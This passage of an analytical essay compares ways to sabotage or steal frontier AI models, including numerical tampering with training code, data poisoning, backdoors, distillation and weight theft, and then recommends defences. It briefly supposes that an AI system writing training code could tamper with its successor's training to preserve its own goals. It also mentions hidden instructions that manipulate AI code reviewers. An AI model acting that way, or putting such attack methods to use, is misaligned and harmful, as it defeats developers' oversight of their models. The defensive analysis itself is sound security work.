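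The best-known prosecution concerns Linwei Ding, who worked on software for Google's data centres. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* describes the charges from March 2024. Prosecutors alleged that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files over about a year while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups, and that he pasted the material into a notes application and converted it to PDFs to avoid detection. Google learned about some of the uploads in December 2023. A jury convicted him in January 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The stolen files described the technology of Google's data centres, and the reported charges did not mention model weights. Almost any data-transfer limit designed to protect a terabyte would also let 500 documents through.

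A widely reported arrest in October 2026 involved even less data. On 30 September, OpenAI's security staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company then put a camera in the room, which the FBI says filmed an engineer checking behind the television. Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that he had joined the product team in July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting, or trying to intercept, conversations. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). The allegation is therefore one of espionage, and no court has yet ruled on it.

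RAND's 2026 report emphasizes that know-how can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A microphone might capture a useful research idea, though it would be impractical for stealing a trillion model weights. Rivals who already have enough computing power may learn more from such an idea than from a finished model, because they can apply the idea to their next model.

Intruders have also reached the internal systems of leading laboratories. The Indian Express describes three such cases:

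- In 2023 a hacker took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI said the hacker reached only channels that were open to the whole company.
- In July 2026 three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts with the help of an Anthropic model. They then reached some internal systems, including the repository that held most of the company's code.
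- In late October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral Systems claimed to have entered Anthropic's systems and seen discussions of sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic user records.

OpenAI says that the repository does not contain model weights and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere. The repository would therefore have been little use to someone trying to steal weights, but it might have been exactly what a saboteur wanted. The Reuters report does not indicate whether the Hacktron researchers could have changed the code as well as read it. Even read-only access would show a saboteur which code OpenAI runs.

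Intruders can sometimes use a model without stealing its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. The key let them reach Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and said that nobody had taken weights. This ended the contractors' access, but someone with a copy of the weights could have kept using the model.

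No one seems to have publicly confirmed a theft of a closed frontier model's weights. This is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security specialists RAND interviewed said most of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so the developer would notice nothing missing.

### Copying a model through its answers

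A rival may be able to get part of the benefit of stealing weights without breaking in. In distillation, they send many questions to someone else's model, collect the answers and train their own model to imitate them. RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes. It separately lists model extraction, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to work out its weights or other internal details.

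Distillation can be cheap. If a rival collects one billion tokens of answers at $10 per million, it pays $10,000, a hundredth of the budget RAND assigns to a criminal group at level 3. The text takes up about 4 gigabytes, compared with 1,000 for the weights in the earlier example. Limits on outbound data don't prevent this, because the developer's own service delivers the answers to the rival as a paying customer.

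Distillation is only a partial substitute for stealing the weights, though. The rival still needs a reasonably good model to start from and must pay to train it further. That model learns only from the answers the rival requested, and may handle unfamiliar problems much worse than the original. The developer can also refuse dangerous requests, which makes distillation a poor way to obtain the blocked abilities. A thief with the weights could try to remove those refusals by fine-tuning.

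RAND's level 3 includes a cap on how many answers one account can obtain and monitoring for suspicious questions. A rival could spread the billion tokens over 1,000 accounts, each collecting a million, which might look like ordinary business use. If the developer noticed a pattern, it could close the accounts, but the rival would keep the answers already collected. The specialists RAND consulted agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain. Even so, a company that mainly wants to catch up could try distillation before risking an attempt to steal the weights, and would learn from its own model's test scores whether distillation had worked.

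## The four routes compared

An attacker who can copy a laboratory's model, or train a passable imitation on its outputs, needs a particular reason to corrupt the training arithmetic instead. The table compares numerical tampering with data poisoning, weight theft and ordinary pipeline malware (altered packages that steal credentials or give the attacker remote control). The entries for effort and risk of discovery are judgements based on the known cases, since nobody has measured either.

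| Route | Access needed | Effort | Control over the effect | Time to payoff | Discovery risk | Best-documented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical tampering | Ability to change a shared framework or one laboratory's training code | High for an outsider, low for an insider | Good for a backdoor once the code runs, poor for quiet sabotage | Weeks to months; for a backdoor, after release | Low for a small error, high if training slows or quality drops sharply | fast16, which falsified engineering simulations |
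| Data poisoning | None for public web text, insider access for private data | Low for a simple trigger, high for complex behaviour | Poor, because the attacker cannot choose who collects the data | Months or longer, after release | Low, and the author is hard to identify | The 250-document study, a laboratory experiment |
| Weight theft | Read access to the weights and a way to get them out | High against a well-protected laboratory | Complete, because the thief has the model | Hours or days after copying | Moderate during copying, lower afterwards | The LLaMA and Mistral leaks, neither of them a break-in at a laboratory |
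| Pipeline malware | Publishing rights to a package the victim installs | Low to moderate | Good, because the malware runs the attacker's commands | Minutes to hours | High, but often too late to prevent theft | LiteLLM, March 2026 |

Data poisoning has also been reported outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on this text, and users could then bypass the model's safety restrictions. Pliny worked alone and needed no access to DeepSeek's systems. Banerjee and Aarne cite an account that Pliny co-wrote, which is weaker evidence than an experiment with a clean model for comparison.

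Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned data the main threat to the integrity of frontier models, and give other methods lower priority because they are easier to detect. For example, adding random noise to a model's weights makes the loss jump, and developers can compare it with the values they recorded at earlier checkpoints. This argument is good for sudden changes to the weights but less convincing for training code that has been wrong since the first step, because the developers then have no clean record of the same run. Banerjee and Aarne do not analyze bugs planted in training infrastructure to slow development, though they call such attacks "quite plausible", especially in an AI arms race.

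### What the attacker gives up

The main argument against tampering with numerics is that an attacker could put the same access to better use. Code that alters gradients has to run inside the training process, which holds the current weights in memory, saves them to disk and usually has credentials for the laboratory's storage. An attacker who controls such code can therefore generally read the weights as well as corrupt them. RAND calls the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work.

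Stealing model weights or passwords also takes less specialized knowledge than tampering with the numerics. Finding large files and copying them out is much the same task for any model architecture. A saboteur has to learn which functions the training run uses, then choose an error large enough to matter but small enough to be mistaken for chance. A thief can also check the result immediately by loading the model or trying the password, while a saboteur who wants to stay hidden usually can't confirm that the error worked.

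An attacker could both steal a model and sabotage its training, but the two aims conflict. A state that expects to steal a laboratory's next model would make that model less valuable by spoiling the training run. It would also risk an investigation that might end its access to the laboratory's research. The sensible order is to steal first and sabotage later, if at all.

The argument is weaker for an outsider who has no account at the laboratory, cannot read its weights, and can only propose changes to a public framework. This attacker may find a numerical change easier to place than code that collects passwords, because a reviewer would recognize the purpose of the password code but might take a faulty average for a mistake. However, the person behind the XZ Utils backdoor was in a similar position and chose to hide a general-purpose backdoor instead.

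### When stealing is not enough

Strict limits on outgoing data can prevent the theft of weights without preventing sabotage. They do little to protect passwords, which take up almost no space, but stolen passwords are not much use if nobody can reach the laboratory's network from outside. If a laboratory isolated its training cluster this thoroughly, an attacker could do little besides sabotage. The laboratory would still have to bring in software updates, and one of them could carry a numerical change, but the attacker would have to guess which code the laboratory ran.

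Careful selection of training data makes code more attractive relative to poisoning, though the selection would have to be very strict. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. If 287,000 poisoned tokens are enough to plant a backdoor, the attacker has to supply

287,000 / 0.001 = 287,000,000

tokens for enough of them to get through. For a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens, that is still only 0.00029% of the text. An attacker might find it easier to publish a thousand times as many documents than to spend two years earning the right to change a framework. A filter this good would probably also discard a lot of useful text, which the calculation ignores.

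Data selection does not necessarily push an insider towards code either, because an insider can poison the private examples used in post-training, which Banerjee and Aarne suspect receive less scrutiny than web text. In Phantom Transfer, an attack they describe, a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

If the attacker only wants to harm the laboratory, a copy of the model is worthless to them, and the alternative to numerical tampering is cruder sabotage. Someone with access to the training machines could delete checkpoints or crash jobs. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also lists physical methods, such as hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage a data centre's connection to the power grid. These attacks take effect immediately, but the laboratory notices at once and starts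 repairs. A numerical error could waste more time because the laboratory doesn't know about it. Tampering is better than cutting a cable only if the attacker needs to stay hidden or can keep the error going for longer than the repairs would take.

An attacker may also need an effect that outlasts their access. A laboratory can cancel stolen passwords, and a stolen model becomes outdated, but a backdoor stays in the model wherever its owner deploys it. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass hidden behaviour to its successors by writing some of their training text. Data poisoning can have the same lasting effect without access to code, so the need for a lasting effect is a reason to tamper with numerics only when the attacker cannot get at the data. This need does not justify quiet sabotage, because the laboratory's next model will be unaffected if it trains on clean code.

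### Why upstream changes often miss

An upstream change is one made in the public project from which a laboratory takes its software. It reaches the intended training run only if the laboratory adopts a release that contains it before the run begins, and then uses the altered function. Suppose the chance of adoption is 60%, and the chance that the laboratory uses the shared version of that function is 50%. The chance of reaching the run is then

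0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

or 30%, even after the project has accepted the change.

Both numbers are guesses, because laboratories seldom publish the details of their software. A laboratory that pins its versions, fixing the exact release of each package and upgrading only on purpose, may skip the altered release entirely. If it does adopt that release, pinning helps the attacker, because the laboratory keeps running the faulty code after other users have received a correction. A private fork reduces reach further, since its maintainers can choose which upstream changes to copy. A laboratory may also have written its own kernels to replace the slowest standard functions, which are among those that matter most in a large run.

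Laboratories nevertheless use a great deal of outside software. *Implications of the AI security gap* guesses that a list of everything researchers use at a frontier laboratory would be longer than the article itself. This helps an attacker who wants to steal passwords much more than one who wants to corrupt gradients, because almost any package on that list can read files on the machine where it runs, while only a few take part in the arithmetic of training.

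An upstream change also affects everyone else who uses the function. Suppose 1,000 organizations run it, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing the error and tracing it. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%, although the target's own chance of noticing is only 0.1%. In practice the chances are not independent, because organizations may run the same tests and overlook the same fault. But a researcher with an odd result and some spare time could still expose an operation aimed at someone else.

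The bystanders may include the attacker's own side, since a state's universities and companies may train their models with the same framework as its rivals. The state could warn them, but a warning that reached enough people to be useful would probably leak. It could instead write code that activates only in the target's runs, much as fast16 left car-crash simulations alone. It would then need detailed knowledge of the target's models and settings, and the conditions in the code would look suspicious to anyone who read them.

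Changing one laboratory's private code avoids most of these problems. The attacker knows that the laboratory uses the code, can check whether the change is still there, and affects no one else. An insider can also watch the results and adjust the error, which an upstream contributor cannot do. But the attacker is somewhat closer to the victim, and an investigation would begin with the few people who could have made the change and the records of who did. An upstream contributor can use a false name and live in another country, but their change remains in a public history that anyone can examine for years afterward.

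### Criminals, insiders and rival firms

Criminals have little reason to tamper with numerics. Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated groups off their list of main threats because corrupting a model earns little compared with ransomware, data theft or stealing the weights. They discuss one possible exception, in which an attacker biases a model used by investment funds towards certain shares and buys those shares before the funds do. The attacker would have to predict how far the model would sway the funds, time the purchases correctly and avoid regulators' attention. Even then, it is easier to teach a model an opinion about a company through text than by changing the gradients. For most criminals, pipeline malware is the best of the four routes.

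Insiders are harder to generalize about because they can get access with so little effort. A foreign government would normally gain more by having a recruit steal documents and weights, which have value whatever happens to the current training run. Someone with a grievance may want to cause damage, and numerical tampering lets them do it without an obvious act of destruction. The allegations against the ByteDance intern fit this motive, although the company has not shown that he altered any arithmetic.

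Insiders face serious legal risk, though the law is not entirely settled. Banerjee and Aarne write that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. They expect prosecutors to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in most other cases, but know of no court that has applied it to employees who corrupt a model through access they legitimately held. They also worry about executives, who can override security controls and justify unusual access. An executive would have little reason to make the company's own model worse, and would more likely want it to have a hidden loyalty, meaning a tendency to advance one person's interests without any trigger.

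Banerjee and Aarne included AI systems among the possible insiders. A system used to write training code might have goals its developers did not intend, and might tamper with its successor's training to preserve them. They doubted that existing models were capable enough, but expected this could change soon. Such a system would have the access that makes numerical tampering easy, and unlike a human thief, it might aim mainly to shape the next model's goals.

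A rival firm has stronger reasons to copy a competitor than to sabotage it. If it delays one of five competitors, the other four also gain customers, but the rival alone bears the cost and the risk of prosecution. Sabotage makes more commercial sense in a market with only two serious competitors, because the rival would gain most of the victim's lost business. Even then, distillation would improve the rival's own product with far less legal risk.

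### What delay is worth to a state

States are the most plausible users of quiet sabotage, because they may value delaying a competitor for its own sake. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for this. If a state expects a rival to gain overwhelming power by being first to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, it has a strong motive to disrupt the rival's project. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

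Hendrycks and colleagues describe hackers who quietly degrade a rival's training process, and compare this with Stuxnet. Numerical tampering would be one way to do it, though they do not single it out. Quiet sabotage is near the bottom of their ladder of possible actions, which rises through open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres.

Delaney breaks the argument into three premises and gives each a rough probability. There is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States gets superintelligence alone, a 60% chance that it will then attack US AI projects, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down:

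0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Delaney describes this 25% as the chance that these dynamics will slow AI development by at least six months. But the second premise already requires a six-month delay, so by the same figures the chance of such a delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, whether or not the United States backs down. Neither figure is much evidence about numerics, because both cover attacks ranging from hacking to nuclear strikes.

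A six-month delay would be hard to achieve by corrupting arithmetic. If each successful change wastes three weeks before engineers remove it and return to a clean checkpoint, the attacker would need about nine successes in a row. If the engineers have a 30% chance of recognizing sabotage each time, the chance that all nine pass as bugs is 0.7⁹, or about 4%. If each change wastes three months, the attacker would need only two, and the chance that both pass as bugs is 49%. Quiet sabotage therefore has strategic value only if the laboratory fails to notice for months that something is wrong.

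Hidden tampering is also a poor deterrent. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to critics that states can use early, limited attacks to show a rival that it has crossed a line, but a laboratory that mistakes the attack for a bug does not get that message. The paper also argues that MAIM can work even if the victim never identifies the attacker. That seems right, but the victim must at least know that somebody attacked it. Tampering might delay a rival in secret, but the attacker would have to give up that secrecy to change the rival's plans.

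A false claim of tampering might even achieve some of the same effects. Delaney suggests that China could insert malicious code into US training runs, or merely claim to have done so, and that either might stop the United States from trusting its own models in sensitive uses. A bluff requires no access and no knowledge of the software. The United States might ignore a bluff without some proof, but proof of a break-in would probably be enough, and that is easier to get than a working backdoor.

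Several critics doubt that the strategy would work. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that sabotage might fail, that a victim could move its training elsewhere, and that the threat of retaliation might deter the attack. They note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that giving in to the threat would leave a state about as badly off as suffering the attack, since it loses its programme either way. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats could still push a determined state towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection.

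Another difficulty is knowing when to act, which AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* discusses. *Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt to frontier AI development, looks for changes that would let the proposal meet the conditions for deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that those conditions are narrow. Security at the leading projects would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and other non-state attackers, but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and interfere with it. A laboratory that reached RAND's highest security level would be too secure to meet the second requirement.

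Quiet methods are less likely than bombing to escalate a conflict. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports the views of Jacob Stokes, a former US national security official, on what the United States should do if China is about to build AI that matches human intelligence. He recommends trying infiltration or cyberattack first, since these might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and treats bombing as the last and most dangerous option. A state choosing among these options could reasonably prefer corrupting training code to launching missiles. But sabotage doesn't have this advantage over theft, which is no more likely to start a war.

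Wildeford and Delaney think China could probably steal a US model, which would let it stay competitive without stopping anyone's training. A commenter on their essay who defends MAIM says theft is arguably a form of sabotage too, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. On either view, theft achieves much of what sabotage would and also gives the thief a working model.

The value of stealing weights depends on having enough computers to run the model. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might leave it behind even with identical models, and that Russia may have more reason to attack than China because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. A state that can do little with stolen weights therefore has more reason to prefer sabotage to theft.

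The victim can also make delay less useful to the attacker. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the whole US AI ecosystem more resilient, so that an attack disrupts progress less. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between rivals. If several laboratories are at a similar stage and do not share the altered code, spoiling one run delays the country very little.

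Banerjee and Aarne think large investments in AI sabotage are unlikely at current AI capabilities, because there is no urgent race between the United States and China and AI is not yet essential to developing weapons. They expect this could change soon. The value of delaying a rival depends on what governments believe about AI, so it could rise quickly even if the attacks became no easier.

### A worked example

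Suppose a state wants to choose between stealing a model and spoiling its training. RAND cites an outside estimate that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, which is the only sourced figure in this example. Newer frontier models probably cost much more. Hendrycks and Khoja mention billions of dollars' worth of hardware, but a laboratory uses its hardware for many training runs, so that figure is not the cost of a single run.

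Assume that a stolen model is worth $78 million to the state, the amount it saves on training. Assume also that a completely wasted run is worth the same, so that every dollar the laboratory loses counts as a dollar gained by the state. This second assumption favors sabotage. All the other numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Theft after a break-in | Altered private code after a break-in | Altered shared framework |
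|---|---|---|---|
| P(access) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| P(reach) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| P(survives review and tests) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P(intended effect) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Chance of success | 16.2% | 9% | 1.35% |
| Chance of success × $78 million | $12.6 million | $7.0 million | $1.1 million |
| Effort | $5 million | $5 million | $2 million |
| P(discovery) × cost of discovery | 0.5 × $2 million | 0.3 × $2 million | 0.5 × $2 million |
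| **Expected gain** | **$6.6 million** | **$1.4 million** | **−$1.9 million** |

For theft, "reach" means getting from the point of entry to the weights, and "surviving review" means finishing the copy before anyone stops it. The example leaves out data poisoning, which rarely causes delay, and treats pipeline malware as one way of breaking in.

Theft has the highest expected gain, while the upstream change is expected to lose money. If an insider already had access and the effort cost nothing, the expected gains would rise to $24.3 million for theft and $13.4 million for altering private code.

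The ranking of theft and private sabotage is not very secure. Changing any one of these assumptions reverses it:

- The chance of finishing the copy falls from 60% to below about 35%, perhaps because the laboratory limits outgoing data.
- The chance that the sabotage has its intended effect rises from 40% to above about 70%, as it might for an insider who can watch the results.
- The value of a wasted run rises from $78 million to above about $136 million, while the value of the stolen model stays the same.

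The last of these matters most to a state, because a probability cannot exceed one but the value of delay has no fixed limit. However, a state that badly wants to win a race would also value its rival's model more, and if both values rise together, theft remains the better choice. With these probabilities and large sums at stake, sabotage is better only when delaying the rival is worth at least about 1.8 times as much as having its model. That could be true of a state with few computers of its own.

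An upstream change would need a far greater increase in value to be a better option than theft. It would have to be worth more than about $714 million, or around nine times the cost of the run, mostly because its odds of success are low at every stage and multiply together.

Other changes make sabotage look worse. If the laboratory returns to a checkpoint and loses only a quarter of the run, altering private code loses $3.8 million instead of gaining $1.4 million. If discovery costs $20 million instead of $2 million, because it leads to sanctions or retaliation, both theft and altering private code lose money, and altering the code still loses more than theft.

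### What silence can show

Successful numerical sabotage may leave no public record, so the lack of known cases proves little. The estimates above could be badly wrong without anyone knowing.

But an absence of cases cannot be evidence that the attack is common. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that numerical sabotage of AI training is common. If it is, they expect an 80% chance of seeing no confirmed public case, because it is so hard to detect. If it is rare, they expect a 99% chance. Having seen none, they should revise their estimate to

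(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.08

or 8%. The silence has barely changed their mind, and it has moved them slightly towards thinking the attack is rare. If they had expected it to leave no trace at all, they would stay at 10%.

Theft and data poisoning can also go unnoticed. Hidden cases would change the ranking only if there were more of them for numerics tampering than for theft, and secrecy alone gives no reason to think there are. Better evidence could come from a recovered copy of altered training code, or from leaked intelligence files like those that first revealed fast16's name.

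## Where laboratories should spend review effort

A laboratory can decide to protect access first without knowing how common numerical sabotage is, because every attack on its training code begins with access. Suppose 100 attackers try to get into its software, five to alter the arithmetic and the rest to get passwords, weights or general control. Access rules that keep out half of the 100 would stop 50 attacks. A numerical test that catches nine out of ten altered calculations would stop at most 4.5. These figures are invented, but at the same success rates, the test would stop as many attacks as the access rules only if about 56 of the 100 were numerical.

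### Controls on access

In several known compromises, attackers used credentials that should have expired or been out of reach. An old publishing token still worked at Ultralytics, and before the March 2026 attack LiteLLM kept its publishing credentials where a compromised security scanner could read them. A laboratory can avoid both mistakes by issuing credentials that expire after a single release and by keeping scanners and tests off the machines that publish. The machines that build the laboratory's own training software need the same protection, since whoever controls them can alter every copy at once.

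The laboratory should also pin its outside packages, record a checksum for each file (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does), and wait before adopting new releases. The malicious versions of torchtriton, Ultralytics and LiteLLM all disappeared within about five days, so a one-week wait would have kept them out. It would not have kept out the XZ Utils backdoor, which lasted about five weeks. Waiting also delays security fixes, so urgent ones need a faster process.

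A second person should approve every change to training code, as RAND's third security level already requires for sensitive access. Software has to enforce this requirement, because people skip rules that slow them down. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) describes a way to detect code that entered Linux without public review. Some of this code fixed serious security flaws, but the study found evidence that some maintainers bypassed review on purpose. It concluded that an attacker could use the same gap to insert malicious code.

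Signing is useful, but a valid signature shows only that a package came from a particular key or pipeline and that nobody has changed it since, not that the code is harmless. In LiteLLM's second compromise, in October 2026, the company's own pipeline signed the malicious release. Rahaman and colleagues make a similar point about reproducible builds, which let others rebuild a package from its source and check that they get the same file. A correctly signed and reproducibly built extension can still alter weights when it runs.

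| Control | What it establishes | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The package came from the expected key or pipeline | Anything an attacker gets that pipeline to sign |
| Pinned version with checksum | Every machine installs the same file | A fault already in that file |
| Reproducible build | The package matches its source code | A fault in the source code |
| Second-person approval | Two accounts accepted the change | Two stolen accounts, or a flaw that both people missed |

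### Which numerical code deserves expert reading

Few people can read numerical code well, so a laboratory should have them read its own private code before PyTorch's or JAX's. The private code is certain to run in the laboratory's training jobs, and nobody outside can notice a fault in it. As Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov noted, many copies of popular machine learning code are proprietary, with unclear review procedures.

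The loss and the optimizer are the best place to start, because a fault in either can affect every weight and the code is usually short. For a private fork, reviewers can concentrate on the differences from the public version. Custom kernels take longer to review. It is hard to tell by reading a fast kernel whether it rounds correctly, so reviewers should also compare its results with those of a slow, simple version of the same operation.

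Runtime extensions deserve attention because they can reach gradients and weights without appearing in the training scripts. Rahaman and colleagues recommend disabling any extension interfaces the laboratory doesn't use. Automated scanning is a poor substitute for disabling them. Rahaman's team ran five malware scanners on their malicious extension, and none identified it as a threat, because the public rules they surveyed don't cover this kind of code. Their own detector, which looked for unusual timings and internal values, did no better than guessing.

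Many people already read and use the popular upstream functions, so an extra hour of reading is less likely to find something new. The exception is a function that the laboratory runs with unusual settings. DeepSpeed's missing gradients, for example, affected only one configuration.

### How well reviewers catch planted flaws

In August 2020, University of Minnesota researchers ran the best-known test of human reviewers. Using false names, they sent Linux developers "hypocrite commits", small patches that looked helpful but were meant to introduce vulnerabilities. According to the Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board's *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021), developers found the fault in all three faulty patches. They accepted a fourth, which was accidentally valid because its author had misunderstood the surrounding code. The board was defending its own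 community's work, but the university agreed with the board's findings, apart from an omitted email address, in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). The researchers withdrew their paper.

Three successes are weak evidence, because reviewers who caught only 60% of such patches would still have a 22% chance of catching three in a row. The board also re-examined 435 contributions connected with the university, most of them apparently sincere bug fixes. It listed 39 that needed reverting or fixing and another 25 that other developers had already corrected, so reviewers had missed problems in about one in seven. This is discouraging because a planted numerical error can look just like an ordinary mistake.

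More recent studies have tested AI reviewers. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) found that AI systems detected 50% to 60% of planted attacks when they reviewed one proposed change at a time, but only 16% to 22% when they reviewed many together. The attacks were security flaws, mostly in web software, so these rates are only a rough guide to numerical code. The few results for training code are worse. AI reviewers never noticed the secret-stealing code, and almost none of the students noticed GradLock.

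*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents can replace human inspection. It concedes that an agent may overlook mistakes typical of its own model family, and that a contributor could hide instructions in the code to manipulate an AI reviewer. It suggests using several independent agents, perhaps based on different models, and requiring them all to agree. If three agents each caught 55% of attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, 0.45³, or about 9%, of attacks would get past all three. If the agents tended to miss the same attacks, as many as 45% could.

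AI has also increased the amount of code to review. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. If people still write as much as they used to, an AI share of 80% means that the total has grown to

1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

times its former size. The same reviewers could then spend only a fifth as long on each line. People may write less now, in which case the increase is smaller. Either way, laboratories will probably have to let AI systems review most changes and save their experts for the numerical code.

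### Testing the loss and the gradient

Reading code is more reliable when tests support it. An engineer can work out the correct loss for a small example by hand and write a test that fails if the software gives a different number. Such a test, using one short text and one long one, would have exposed the gradient accumulation error immediately. The tests that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined checked the shape of the loss, which does not reveal a wrong value.

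A similar test can check the gradient. The engineer changes one weight, w, by a small amount, h, in each direction and measures how the loss, L, responds:

gradient ≈ [L(w + h) − L(w − h)] / 2h

If L(w) = (w − 3)² and w = 5, the gradient should be 4. With h = 0.01, the central difference formula gives (4.0401 − 3.9601) / 0.02 = 4. This test detects a gradient that doesn't match the loss, but it can't detect an error in the loss itself, so the laboratory also needs a separate test of the loss. Results normally vary between GPU runs, which makes exact comparisons difficult. Small tests can avoid most of this problem by running on a CPU at high precision, which is slower but hardly matters for tests of this size.

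### Recomputing sampled steps

A fixed test may miss code that acts only under certain conditions, so a laboratory should also recompute some steps from real training runs. It has to do this with separately sourced software. That kind of independent check would have exposed fast16. Switching from PyTorch to JAX may not be enough if both call the same chip maker's libraries. Recomputing the steps on a different make of chip would be a better check.

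Suppose altered code is active in a share p of the training steps, and the laboratory recomputes n steps chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them is an altered step is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the tampered code is active in 1% of steps, recomputing 300 randomly chosen steps with a second version of the important calculations gives a 95% chance of including at least one affected step. In a run of a million steps, that is 0.03% of the work, or 0.3% if the second version is ten times slower. The larger burden falls on engineers, who have to maintain the second version and save the weights, batch and random numbers for each sampled step.

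They also have to decide how much disagreement to accept. Rahaman and colleagues warn that the comparison must allow for harmless numerical differences without letting an attack through. It helps to check the direction of the differences as well as their size. Suppose rounding typically shifts a value by 0.01, and is equally likely to shift it up or down. Over 10,000 independent values, the average shift should be only about

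0.01 / √10,000 = 0.0001

A consistent bias of 0.001 would be too small to notice in any one value, but it would be ten times larger than the expected average. The flash attention failure came from a bias of this kind. If Jin and colleagues' fine-tuning results hold more generally, backdoors should be easier to detect, because planting one required changes far larger than rounding errors.

### Auditing random numbers

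The simplest audit of random numbers is to save the seed and use clean software to regenerate some of the choices made from it, such as the initial weights and the order of the batches. The regenerated choices should match the originals exactly. Choices that engineers did not record, or that came from several sources, need another method.

Prabhu and colleagues built a tool called RNGGuard for this purpose and tested it on PyTorch. It first searches the source code for functions that depend on random numbers. In its static mode, it then replaces insecure sources of randomness while the program runs. In its dynamic mode, it tests whether samples of 100 numbers follow the expected distribution. When the researchers altered a function to draw a model's initial weights from the wrong distribution, RNGGuard detected the change and restored the correct distribution.

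The timings are for one pass through the data when training a small image model on a single GPU. The private training used differential privacy, including its protective noise.

| Type of training | Checks on random numbers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 15 seconds |
| Ordinary | Static mode | 22 seconds |
| Ordinary | Dynamic mode | 132 seconds |
| Private | None | 55 seconds |
| Private | Full testing, with training paused during each test | 571 seconds |
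| Private | Full testing alongside training | 374 seconds |
| Private | Testing every tenth sequence alongside training | 108 seconds |

The paper also gives an overhead of 16.5% for static mode in private training and 650% for dynamic mode. The second figure doesn't match the increase from 55 to 571 seconds, which is about 940%, but either figure makes full testing too slow for routine use on models like this one. Static mode's overhead is acceptable, and the mode is most useful in private training, where the noise has to be unpredictable. The relative overhead might be lower for a large language model, which does far more arithmetic per random number, but Prabhu and colleagues did not test one.

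The tool also produces false alarms. It issues a warning when a sample would be less than 1% likely if the numbers were sound, so about one sound sample in 100 will trigger a false warning. In 10,000 tests, that is about 100. Engineers would do better to watch whether the warning rate rises well above 1% than to investigate each warning.

Prabhu and colleagues note that Sigstore and in-toto, two systems for securing software releases, would not solve this problem. They can protect a package from tampering, but not from insecure code already in the project.

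### Comparing the computational graph

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed a defence against attacks like their own. When a framework computes the loss, it records the operations in a computational graph, which backpropagation uses to find the gradient. Code that secretly adds a second loss has to run the model again, which adds operations to the graph. They suggested having an expert check and sign a clean graph, which the training software would then compare with the actual graph at every step. Occasional checks are not enough, because the attack can work well even if it is active in only some steps.

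The defence assumes that the attacker can change the loss code but not the optimizer or the signed graph. It would therefore probably miss coarser rounding inside a kernel, as well as (A)iSpy's extension, which changes gradients after backpropagation. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov knew of no efficient way to plant a backdoor from the loss code alone without changing the graph.

Signed graphs are also awkward to maintain. An expert has to approve a new one whenever researchers change the model. Rahaman and colleagues note that software can legitimately rearrange the same graph in different ways to make it faster. The defence makes most sense for a long, expensive run whose design is already settled.

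### Dividing 100 hours

The table gives one way to divide 100 hours of review each month. The hours are judgements, and they leave out the initial work of building the tests and the second implementation.

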